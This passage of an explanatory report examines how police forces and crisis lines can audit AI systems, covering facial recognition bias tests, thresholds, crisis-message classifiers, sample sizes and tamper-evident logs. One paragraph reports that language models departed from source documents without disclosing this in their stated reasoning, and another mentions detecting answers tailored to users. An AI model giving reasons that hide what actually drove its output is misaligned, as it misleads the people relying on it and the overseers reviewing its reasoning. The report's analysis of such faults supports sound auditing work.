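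More general tools have done worse. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Claude could see the conversation and, in some tests, use one of three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three had previously helped to find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The tools' descriptions rarely connected cause and effect. When the edited feature did cause the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated this in only 0.6% of cases.

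Karvonen and colleagues established the true causes of a model's behavior by editing the prompt and running the model again. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce. When they renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts. The original names had apparently caused the error. A full automated investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1–2.

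Most police forces and charities couldn't inspect a model's internals, because they would usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that sends text to the vendor's computers and returns the model's reply. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, point out that an API gives no access to the model's internal numbers and that vendors have strong commercial reasons to withhold them. A police force could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would need specialists, and Karvonen's results suggest that they might learn little from the internals that they couldn't learn by editing the input. An API is enough for editing the input and comparing the replies, as long as the vendor doesn't change the model between runs.

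### Relins and Birks's case for a pause

Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue more broadly in their preprint, which has not yet been peer reviewed, that the work of building a narrow tool such as EBIT also makes it possible to check the tool. Developers have to define the task, collect cases with known outcomes and measure errors. They can then compare error rates between ethnic groups, for example, or test which inputs matter. An organisation using a general-purpose model can skip these steps, because somebody can write a prompt and get a tool that appears to work.

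Prose is also much harder to check than a score. There is no agreed definition of a correct summary, and a summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, as with the woman who named her attacker. The wording may also be biased, for example if a model describes one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed". Relins and Birks argue that human review doesn't solve the problem, because checking a summary properly means repeating the work that the software was meant to save.

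Relins and Birks conclude that police should pause all operational use of general-purpose models until there are methods and findings that show how the models behave in specific police tasks. An independent body with regulatory powers would decide when the evidence is enough. The pause would cover any system that uses a general-purpose model at any step, however narrow the finished product looks, so it would include Victoria's summaries. They see little sense in exempting "low-stakes" uses, because a routine summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about a child.

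### Restricting the model to fixed labels

Relins and Birks's argument is weakest when the output isn't prose. A crisis line could restrict a general-purpose model to "high", "medium" or "low", as in the Humberside Police trial. A wrong answer is then clearly defined again, and testers can count errors and compare them between groups. *Biases in the Blind Spot* shows that part of this is practical. The researchers used only yes-or-no decisions, edited applications and a standard statistical test to find biases in general-purpose models.

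The test should be repeated for each version of the model and each task, because a vendor may update the model at any time and results for one task are weak evidence about another. Relins and Birks could raise these points as objections, but neither makes the test impossible. Their rule should therefore depend more on the kind of output and less on the kind of model. They are right, however, that an organisation can write a prompt without running the test. A fixed label doesn't make the accompanying reasons faithful, and a crisis line might do better not to ask for reasons.

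### Checking reasons against quotations

When a model writes its reasons in prose, an organisation could require it to support every statement with a quotation from the original report. Ordinary software can then check that the quoted words appear in the report, which would catch many invented details but not omissions. The statement that the woman did not know her attacker would pass, because she wrote that he was a stranger. An accurate quotation also doesn't prove that the quoted words determined a risk level.

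Models also sometimes override their sources. In tests of older models reported in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), GPT-4o's most common failure was departing from a source document without showing this in its reasoning. A Claude Sonnet model more often wrote in its reasoning that the source was misinformation, then departed from it. A reviewer could easily mistake this reasoning for responsible caution, which would be dangerous if the source were a victim's true but unlikely-sounding account.

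A safer approach is to keep summaries out of the scoring. Staff could answer questions like EBIT's from the victim's own words and use the summary only as a reading aid. Relins and Birks would object that this gives up much of the time saved. They are probably right about long case files, but reading a one-page form takes much less time than writing a narrative from it.

### What stated reasons can still reveal

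Stated reasoning carries some information, since the models in Young's study mentioned the hint more often than not. Gema and colleagues measured how much it helps in detecting tailored answers. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, detected such answers with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 when it could see the conversation, the answer and the reasoning. The reasoning contributed only 0.01 to 0.02 of this when the revealing material was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when that material came from a retrieved document. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.02 to 0.03 from the reasoning in every condition. Most of what the reasoning could reveal was apparently already visible in the conversation and the answer.

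The reasons a language model gives are better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a model ranks a texter low and writes that she is "probably seeking attention", the crisis line should investigate, whether or not that judgement determined her rank. Reasons that mention nothing improper are only weak evidence that nothing improper affected the result. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and an organisation should not present the model's reasons as that account unless it has confirmed them by other means.

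### Whether police should pause

A pause is well justified for free-text assessments of suspects or callers, because police have no established way to measure how often these are wrong, and the reasons given with them can mislead. It is harder to justify for fixed labels that a force has tested on its own cases. Summaries fall in between, and Victoria Police could get much of the missing evidence with fairly little work. Officers could take 500 online reports, list the facts in each that matter to an investigation, and count how many of the summaries omit one. At ten minutes a report (an invented figure), this would take about 83 hours, compared with the roughly 1,500 hours a year that the summaries may save. If 2% of summaries omitted an important fact (also invented), about 600 reports a year would reach officers without it.

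## Testing a system by its errors

An officer could count the facts missing from Victoria Police's summaries without knowing how the language model writes them. Auditors can test other ranking systems in a similar way, by giving them cases with known answers and counting the mistakes.

An auditor first has to define what the system is meant to do. If a facial recognition search correctly identifies a man in a CCTV still who turns out to be a bystander, an audit of face matching would count this as a success, although the police have the wrong man. The auditor then tests the system on cases with known answers, using the same version and settings as staff. The auditor needs to count false positives and missed cases separately for each demographic group, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. An update can change these figures, so each new version needs its own test. British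 police also have a legal reason to test by group, since the Court of Appeal held in the 2020 Bridges case that South Wales Police had not done enough to check its live facial recognition software for bias.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. According to POST, 10 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition in 2024–25 were false, or about 0.5%. POST also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which appears to be the same ten errors divided by the millions of faces scanned. Neither figure includes wanted people who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

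### The test of the Police National Database

The fullest public example of such an audit is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search custody photographs in the Police National Database.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) because police records could not supply the known answers. When officers search with a CCTV still, they do not know whether the person in it is in the database. The Metropolitan Police had collected these photographs in 2022 for an earlier test. The photographs included custody-style portraits, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. The researchers mixed the volunteers' portraits with about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally between Asian, Black and white men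 and women.

They then ran two sets of searches. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer, which the software should have returned. In the other 3,914, it had no picture of the volunteer, so the software should have returned nobody. NIST, the American standards institute, describes the same way of measuring false positives, as the share of searches for absent people that return anyone at or above the threshold.

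Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it would always return somebody, even when the right person was absent. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The last four columns give the percentage of searches for absent people that returned a stranger.

| Threshold | Right person returned | Stranger returned, all searches | Black women | White women | White men |
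|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a stranger about 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70 the ratio was about five, but almost three-quarters of the searches for Black women returned a stranger. The lower threshold was worse for every group, though it would seem fairer to anyone who looked only at the ratio.

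The false positive rate also differed between ethnic groups as a whole and between age groups. At a threshold of 0.80, it was 4.0% for Asian volunteers, 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers. It was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for people over 41. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives, but the software then failed to return the right person in about 13% of searches for Black volunteers, 9% for white volunteers and 2% for Asian volunteers.

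A false positive puts a stranger in the database at risk, usually someone from the same group as the person in the search photograph. The number of false matches in each group therefore also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate at 0.70 if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. White men, who were about 69% of the people arrested, would make up 29% of these candidates. Black women, who were 1% of the people arrested, would make up 9%.

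### What the test left out

The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed. Police usually search with images from CCTV, phones, dashcams or doorbells, and the laboratory warns that different image quality may require a different threshold. The laboratory did not test whether the officers who check the results would have rejected the strangers.

The test database was about 1% the size of the real one, which holds some 19 million images. A larger database contains more strangers who might resemble the person in the photograph. If every comparison with a stranger had the same small, independent chance of a false match, the rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would rise to about 19% in the full database. This model is crude because photographs of the same person are not independent and the real database has a different mix of people. But a police force should not assume that the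 percentages in the table apply to its own searches.

The volunteers also included only 60 Black women. Several photographs of one woman provide less information than photographs of several women, so the number of searches overstates the size of the test. The standard error given for the 9.9% figure implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%, which is still far above the rate for white women. The laboratory gives no separate results for the 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity.

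### The threshold that police raised and lowered

According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software returned the right person in over 99% of the relevant searches "at the operational setting used by police". In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The Home Office says the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups at the same setting "in a limited set of circumstances". That phrase understates the problem if it covers about one in ten searches for Black women who are not in the database.

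Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by the journalists Wilding and Boffey, reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision. The council announced the higher threshold to chief constables in November 2024 and lowered it again that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later report by the police inspectorate.

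The council could not choose a threshold from the test results alone. Suppose police run 10,000 searches like the laboratory's, and the right person is in the database in half of them (an invented share). Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds 355 more of the right people and returns strangers in 135 more searches. Many people would accept this if officers check the results carefully. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds only 25 more of the right people and returns strangers in 520 more searches. Lowering it further to 0.70 finds another 15 and returns strangers in another 975 searches.

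Outsiders cannot tell which of these trade-offs the police accepted, because the Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. There is little reason for this secrecy, since knowing the threshold would do little to help a suspect avoid a facial match.

The forces' complaint does not settle the matter either. According to council documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches producing a potential match from 56% to 14%, so three-quarters of the searches that had produced one no longer did. Most of the lost matches may have been false, since even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches in the laboratory's test. But the right people may have scored much lower on blurred CCTV stills than on the volunteers' photographs, in which case investigators lost many good leads.

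Police could have told these possibilities apart by running the original photographs from solved cases at both thresholds, using only cases in which other evidence had identified the offender. The number of leads alone is a poor measure of success, because a false match counts as a lead until someone rules it out.

The council had to weigh victims' interest in finding offenders against the interests of innocent people in the database. It heard from the police forces, but the data protection regulator, the ICO, did not yet know about the bias. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (5 December 2025) says the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before and was disappointed that nobody had told it earlier.

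Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches. The inspectors later could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any such arrests.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same volunteers. Idemia's scores use a different scale. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, the software always returned the right person when they were in the database and never returned anybody when they were not.

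This large improvement shows that the trade-off came partly from using old software. The police used a version that Cognitec released in 2020 and has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The police could have used more accurate software instead of choosing between lost leads and false matches.

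However, the laboratory identified the perfect range from the same photographs it used to measure performance. Finding no errors in 3,914 searches for absent people would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.08% even if the searches were all independent, and searches that reuse the same faces provide weaker evidence. Harder photographs could also lower the right person's score below 3981, so the trade-off might return.

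Results also differed between groups outside the perfect range. At a threshold of 7727, the software returned the right person in 95.3% of searches for Black men and 90.2% of searches for Black women. At 2010, searches for Black women who were not in the database returned a stranger 9.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for white women, though the laboratory did not report the ethnic differences at that threshold as statistically significant. In its *Summary* of the Idemia test (2025), the Home Office says it will monitor performance in use and that police may change the settings "as a matter of operational policy". Police forces could therefore face the same choice again, and someone outside the forces should see the evidence when they make it.

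A good result for one algorithm is weak evidence about another. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports that the laboratory's earlier test of the software used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police found no variation between groups in searches of stored images. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called that test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", quoted in Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, said after the inspectorate's report that police were still using the old algorithm.

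### Testing on crisis messages

Researchers have to test crisis-message systems on real messages because they can't ask volunteers to be suicidal. Swaminathan and colleagues tested Crisis Message Detector 1, their system at Cerebral, on old and live messages. A filter first kept only messages that contained at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A logistic regression then scored those messages by the words and short phrases they contained. This technology is simple by current standards, but the difficulties in testing it apply equally to newer models.

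On 481 old messages, the system found 99% of the crises but also flagged 88% of the non-crisis messages. In October 2022 it ran on all 102,471 messages from patients and found about 97% of the recorded crises. The regression flagged only 3% of the non-crisis messages that passed the filter.

The system had not improved that much. Crises were rare, so the researchers had filled out the old sample with messages that patients sent in the week before a recorded crisis. Even the ones that were not crises were harder to tell from crises than a message about rescheduling an appointment. Such a sample can help estimate missed cases, but researchers have to measure the false positive rate on ordinary messages.

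Swaminathan and colleagues tried to confirm this explanation by removing non-crisis messages from the live data until the share of crises matched the old sample. The AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.82, the same as in the old sample. But AUC compares a random crisis with a random non-crisis, so removing non-crisis messages at random should hardly change it. The paper mentions removing "true negatives", which may mean they removed messages the system had classified correctly. That would lower the AUC automatically, so this check provides little support for the explanation.

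The live miss rate is also uncertain, because the filter discarded 4 crises according to the paper's text but 28 according to a table. The regression missed another 13. In total, the system missed either 17 of 533 crises (about 3%) or 41 of 557 (about 7%).

Both counts include only the crises that somebody noticed. Specialists labelled each message that the system flagged. They learned about other crises only when someone, such as a member of the chat support staff, passed them on, and the researchers presumed that all other messages were safe. Cerebral's policy required staff to pass on every crisis, but the miss rate still depends on how well they followed it. The specialists also knew that the system had flagged the messages they were labelling, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

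It is useful to read a system's errors as well as count them. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, by Broadbent, Grespan and colleagues, does this for a neural network that classified conversations from a regional crisis text service. Of the conversations in which the network missed a risk, 75% included some discussion of suicide, but in 62.5% the texter's initial concerns were resolved by the end. The network had also detected signs of suicidal thoughts in 60.6% of its false positives. Some of these "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the original labels. For triage, though, missing a texter who was in danger when they joined the queue is a serious error even if the conversation ends well.

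The most direct measure of a crisis queue in operation is how long people in danger wait. Swaminathan and colleagues cite figures from Crisis Text Line in which a learned model cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three. The slowest quarter had waited at least 35 minutes, and that minimum fell to 11. Unlike accuracy figures, waiting times include the effects of staffing and the sorting rule.

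### Errors that leave no record

Selective labels are the main obstacle to using an organisation's own records as known cases. In an invented example, a police force uses software to score 1,000 burglary reports, investigates the top 300 and solves 90 of them. It closes the other 700. An auditor can calculate that 30% of the investigated cases were solved, but not how many of the closed cases were solvable. The records would be the same whether none of them were, giving a miss rate of zero, or 70 were, in which case the software missed 70 of 160 solvable cases, or 44%.

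Successful help can also make correct flags look like false positives. In an invented example, a crisis line flags 100 texters, 40 of whom would attempt suicide without help. Its counsellors prevent 30 of those attempts, so only 10 occur. An auditor who judged the flags by later attempts would count 90 false positives, when there were only 60. Retraining the model on these outcomes would be worse, because it could learn to rank messages like those from the 30 texters lower as a result of the counsellors' success.

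A crisis line can reduce this problem by asking clinicians to judge the risk from the opening messages, without seeing the software's score or how the conversation ended. Their judgements will sometimes be wrong, but the counselling that followed won't affect them.

Police activity can also make a wrong score look right. Suppose two men each commit ten offences a year, and police normally catch one offence in ten. Software flags one of the men because of an old arrest, so officers watch him more closely and catch three in ten. After a year, he has three new arrests and the other man has one. An audit based on arrests would find that the software had correctly identified the more active offender. If the force then retrained the software on the new arrests, his score would rise further.

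An auditor should therefore look for evidence that does not depend on where police chose to look, such as surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. These surveys work better for comparing neighbourhoods than individuals. For a score that rates individual suspects, there may be no independent record of who offended. In that case, the auditor should say that the software predicts arrests.

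Facial recognition has a similar loop. Every arrest can add a person's custody photograph to the database, which exposes them to false matches in later searches. Groups that the police arrest more often are therefore more exposed, even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Dangerous cases are rare, so even a busy organisation may have too few of them to compare groups. Suppose a crisis line wants to know whether its software misses 10% of high-risk texters in one group and 5% in another. The usual formula for the number of high-risk cases needed in each group is

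$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two miss rates. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value of $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. This gives

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.0025} \approx 430$$

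These cases must be people who were truly at high risk. If one contact in 100 is high-risk, the crisis line needs about 43,000 contacts from each group. If the smaller group makes up only 5% of contacts, the line needs about 860,000 contacts in total.

Swaminathan and colleagues separately examined Cerebral patients aged 18 to 21. The system missed one of about 41 crises in this group, a miss rate of 2.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 13%, so the system might have worked very well for young patients or quite badly. If crises kept occurring at the same rate, collecting 430 would take more than ten months, and Cerebral might have replaced the model by then.

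Small numbers also make daily results unreliable. Cerebral's system found between 89% and 100% of crises each day, but there were only about 17 recorded crises a day. Missing two of them would put the figure below 90%, so a manager can't conclude from one bad day that the model has deteriorated.

Large differences are easier to detect. Distinguishing a 5% miss rate from a 20% one takes only about 73 high-risk cases per group, so a modest audit can rule out severe unfairness. An organisation that reports it "found no significant difference" should also say how large a difference it could have detected.

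### Running silently and checking the bottom of the list

One remedy is to have the software score every message before anyone relies on it, while staff answer in their usual order without seeing the scores. Auditors then compare the scores with the counsellors' assessments, which the software cannot have influenced. For similar reasons, the Swedish ambulance trial stored scores that dispatchers did not see. A crisis line with 1,000 contacts a day, 1% of them high-risk, would need about 86 days to collect 430 high-risk cases in each of two equally large groups.

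Silent running raises a moral problem if the software works, because texters in danger may wait even though their unseen scores would put them first. This is a reason to set the length of the trial in advance and stop once there is enough evidence. Silent running also doesn't show how much danger texters were in if they gave up before a counsellor answered.

After launch, staff can review a random sample of the cases the software ranked low. In the burglary example, the force might investigate 70 of the 700 closed cases, chosen at random, and solve four. This would suggest that about 40 of the 700 were solvable and that the software's miss rate was about 31%. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 52%, but without the sample the force would know almost nothing about the cases the software missed.

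Crisis lines need larger samples because they are looking for rarer cases. If reviewers read 3,000 random messages from the 92,676 that Cerebral's filter discarded and found no unrecorded crises, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 discarded messages contained one. There could still be about 93 unrecorded crises, enough to raise the miss rate from 3% to about 18%. Reviewers can estimate the miss rate more precisely from the same number of messages by reading a larger share of those that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and adjusting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

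The review has to happen soon enough to help the people it identifies. A counsellor who reads a low-ranked message a week later may improve the software, but will be too late to help the texter.

### Changing one trait at a time

Paired inputs can reveal bias with much less data. An auditor takes one case, changes a single trait and runs both versions, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications. For a crisis line, the auditor might replace "my girlfriend" with "my boyfriend" in messages from men. To test software that scores the audio of domestic abuse calls, like the system in the Humberside trial, the auditor could submit recordings of the same words in different accents.

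Suppose an auditor edits 500 messages in this way, and the change moves 30 of them below the threshold and 10 above it. If the edit were equally likely to move a message in either direction, a split this uneven would occur about once in 450 such tests. The auditor doesn't need to know which texters were in danger, because the two versions of a message describe the same danger and should get the same priority.

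However, this tests only whether the trait affects the score. Two versions of a message can get the same score and both be ranked too low. If teenagers describe suicidal thoughts in slang that was not in the model's training data, changing the stated age in an adult's message will not reveal the problem. The test is harder to apply to faces, because software that edits a person's apparent ethnicity in a photograph may also change the lighting or the shape of the face. The National Physical Laboratory's approach of photographing many real people costs more, but its results are easier to interpret.

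### What access to the model and data adds

The National Physical Laboratory needed very little access to measure the system's errors. Idemia gave it a program that encoded faces and ran searches, and the laboratory could measure the errors from the results. An auditor who can run the software on well-chosen cases is well placed to answer most questions about accuracy and bias.

The auditor does need the scores, though. If a crisis line's software returns only "urgent" or "not urgent", an auditor can measure the errors at the current threshold but not at any other, so managers cannot see how a different threshold would change the errors. The auditor also needs to know which threshold is in use. The public has detailed error rates for the Police National Database at five thresholds, but cannot tell which one is in use.

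Access to the data helps explain why a system fails. Anyone testing Kent's EBIT could notice that its scores were too high, but they would need the researchers' description of their data to trace this to the sampling. Similarly, readers could not tell from the published accuracy figures that the krisenchat test contained duplicated sessions or that victims probably overlapped in the romance fraud data.

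Looking inside the model is most useful for finding faults that ordinary tests are unlikely to trigger. If a dishonest supplier made its software lower the score of everyone with one rare surname, an auditor might run 10,000 random cases without including that name. If the rule were written in readable code, the auditor could find it by reading the code. If the supplier had trained the behaviour into a neural network, the auditor could use the network's internal numbers to calculate which changes to an input affect the score most. That would make the search for failures more efficient than trial and error, but it could still miss some, and the auditor would have to run the suspicious cases to confirm what the model does.

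Police forces and crisis lines should therefore secure the right to test a model before they pay for access to its internals. In August 2026, the ICO recommended that forces regularly check the accuracy of facial recognition and keep comprehensive logs of its use, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Regular checks are possible only if the supplier's contract lets an auditor run each new version before staff use it. The auditor must also be able to confirm that staff are using the tested version, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the auditor may have to take the supplier's word for this, and can only rerun a fixed set of cases periodically to see whether the scores have changed.

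## Records of individual decisions and human review

An audit can establish how often software identifies the wrong person, but a person it has identified wants to know what happened in their own case. To explain that, the police need a record made at the time. They also need to know whether anyone properly checked the match before acting on it, since human review is the safeguard organisations most often cite when asked about software errors.

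### What to keep

The table lists what someone would need to reconstruct one decision.

| Record | Facial recognition search | Crisis-line queue |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Original image, any cropping, and which face the operator chose | Opening messages and their times |
| Version and settings | Algorithm version, database and date | Model version and sorting rule |
| Score and threshold | Score of the match and cut-off in use | Score and any priority band |
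| Competing cases | Every candidate returned, with scores | Others waiting, their scores and the counsellors free |
| What the user saw | Operator's screen, and what the investigator received | Position in the queue and any colour or warning |
| What the user did, and why | Match accepted or rejected, reasons, further enquiries | Conversation opened, and reasons for changing the order |
| Outcome | Charge, release or discovery of a mistake | Risk the counsellor found, or that the texter gave up |

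Some records are easy to lose, including the original image used in a facial recognition search. Officers have uploaded blurred photographs and frames containing several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which summarises a Guardian report. If the police keep only a tidy crop of one face, a defence lawyer cannot see how poor the original was or who else was in it.

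Records also need to include earlier searches for the same person. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that Metropolitan Police staff told the ICO they search the Police National Database only if the force's own system finds no match. The ICO found the documentation of this process lacking. If each search had a 3% chance of returning the wrong person (an invented figure) and the two were independent, the chance of at least one wrong person would be nearly 6%. A record of only the second search would not show this higher chance.

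The software's output may differ from what the user saw. For example, Kent's EBIT hides its score from control-room staff. In a facial search, an operator might look at 20 candidates and send the investigator one photograph, so the investigator would never learn about the other 19.

A user's reason for a decision is most useful if it is written down before the user learns the outcome. An officer who explains a mistaken arrest after a complaint knows that the man was innocent, and will probably remember any doubts and the man's resemblance to the suspect differently.

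### Replaying a decision

With a good enough record, an auditor can replay a decision by running the stored input through the same version of the system, with the same settings, and comparing the result with the log. For EBIT, the auditor can do this with a calculator. A facial search is harder to replay because police constantly add and delete custody photographs, so the auditor also needs a copy of the database as it was on the day of the search. Without that copy, the auditor can still check the logged candidates' scores by comparing their photographs with the original image again, but cannot check whether anyone else in the database scored higher.

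If a supplier replaces its model and deletes the old one, no one can replay the old decisions, and a different score from the new model is not evidence about them. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to keep old versions working for as long as someone might challenge a result. An organisation that rents a language model over the internet may be unable to get such a term, and its own log is then the only evidence.

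Language models can also give a different result when a decision is replayed, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. If a model rates a message "high" 70% of the time and "medium" 30% (invented figures), the log may show "high" and the replay "medium", although nobody has altered anything. An organisation that runs its own model can reduce this problem by storing the random numbers it used. Even with the random choice switched off, tiny rounding differences sometimes change the text, and these can depend on how many other requests the computer is handling.

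An auditor can still run the message through the system 100 times and count the ratings. If about 70 are "high", a logged rating of "high" is plausible. The variation is also a serious problem, because two texters who send identical words may get different priorities by chance.

### Logs that reveal tampering

After a complaint, an organisation may be tempted to edit its log. A tamper-evident log makes edits detectable, though it does not prevent them. It uses hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes its hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to create another file with the same hash.

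Suppose a police force makes four searches in a day, and the hashes of the records are $h_1$ to $h_4$. The software hashes them together in pairs, then hashes the two results:

$$R = H\bigl(H(h_1,h_2),\;H(h_3,h_4)\bigr)$$

This structure is called a Merkle tree, and $R$ is its root. That evening the force sends $R$ to an outside body, such as the police inspectorate. Two years later, a court wants to check the third record. The force hands over the record along with $h_4$ and $H(h_1,h_2)$, and the court's expert recalculates $R$ and compares it with the inspectorate's copy. If anyone has edited the record, the two roots will differ. The expert doesn't need to see the other three records, and would need only 20 hashes even if there were a million records. Putting each day's root into the next day's tree also reveals whether anyone has removed a whole day's records.

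Kareem and Çeliktaş built a prototype of this kind for their signed explanations of credit decisions, using a tree with 32 branches at each level. They say an auditor needs about three hashes to check one of 10,000 records. An ordinary tree of that shape needs the other 31 hashes at each of three levels, or up to 93 in total, which is still a very small file. The prototype produced 4,120 signed records a second on synthetic data. At that speed, producing signed records for a year of British facial searches would take a little over a minute, so the computing required is a poor reason not to do this.

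Kareem and Çeliktaş assume that the organisation writes honest records. If an officer types a false reason, or runs a search outside the logged system, the log will still pass every check. An auditor might catch missing entries by comparing the log with a separate count kept by whoever runs the database, but would have to check the case file to find false reasons.

### Anonymity and deletion on crisis lines

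A full record is less obviously desirable on a crisis line. Some people write only because they can stay anonymous. If a transcript leaked, or an abusive partner obtained it, the texter could come to serious harm. Fuller records could even lead to deaths if fear of them kept people from writing, and it is very hard to measure how many people would be put off. British and European data protection law also bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and gives extra protection to health information.

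As a workable compromise, a crisis line could keep the messages for, say, 30 days, which is enough time to reproduce a score or have a clinician review it. It would then delete the messages but keep the score, model version, queue position, waiting time and the counsellor's risk rating. An auditor could still calculate how long people in danger had waited, but nobody could check a score against the original messages to see whether the model had made an error.

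Texters also need a way to ask about their own wait without giving a name. The crisis line could include a random reference code in its first automatic reply, so that even people who give up before a counsellor answers have one. Anyone who picked up the texter's phone could use the code, so it should show only the waiting time and the reason for it, not the messages.

A log that keeps only the hash of a deleted message can still reveal what the message said, because many crisis messages are short and predictable. Anyone with access to the log could hash "I want to die" and search for a match. The software should add a long random number to each message before hashing it, and destroy that number along with the message.

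If texters who had a long wait were more likely to ask for deletion, the remaining records would make the service look better than it was. The crisis line can correct for this by keeping a count of deletions for each range of waiting times. It can also write a set of invented messages with clinicians and run them through every new version of the model. These will be less varied than real messages, but the line never has to delete them.

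Police face a similar conflict, since every list of candidates contains innocent people. The inspectorate found that some custody photographs that police should have deleted were still searchable. Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, says his photograph dated from 2021, when someone attacked him on a night out and police mistook him for a suspect. They released him, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. Logging every face the software returned would create another collection of such photographs. It would be better to log reference numbers and scores instead, in a file only auditors and courts can open.

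### What the police inspectorate found

Biometric Update reports that British law enforcement bodies make more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition requests (searches of stored images) a year. Two forces each made over 25,000 in the year to March 2026, and several made fewer than 1,000.

In November 2026, after visiting seven forces and the National Crime Agency that spring, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published an inspection of how police use these searches. Inspectors found the searches valuable when officers used them properly, but safeguards varied widely, according to its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. Some forces had their own policies, while others relied on limited national guidance.

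Records of use were poor. The inspectors found that forces often lacked the management information to judge whether the searches helped investigations, and generally could not show that they did. Big Brother Watch makes the stronger claim that forces do not log their use and that people could become suspects with no record of the reason. The inspectors' finding concerns overall statistics, and a force with poor statistics could still keep a good file on each case. But it would have to produce those files to prove it, and the figures on internal audits suggest that many forces could not say how good their files are.

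Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* gives the results, from figures held by the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| Result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
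| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

These figures add up to 43, the number of territorial police forces in England and Wales. Twelve forces met or exceeded the requirement, so it would be unfair to say that only two complied. Some of the 22 may also have done the audits but failed to document them properly. Outsiders cannot tell which ones did, and an auditor without access to the database could not have checked much.

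The 1% rule is weak even when forces follow it. A force with 900 searches a year has to check nine. If one search in 20 led to an arrest without any other evidence (an invented rate), a random sample of nine would contain no such case 63% of the time. Checking every search that led to an arrest and a random sample of the rest would make more sense.

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. By the end of June 2027, every force should have a policy and national bodies should have reviewed the audit rules. By the end of 2027, the chiefs' council should set requirements for management information. This may be practical, since the inspectors praised West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal software for managing and analysing searches.

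### The regulator's audits

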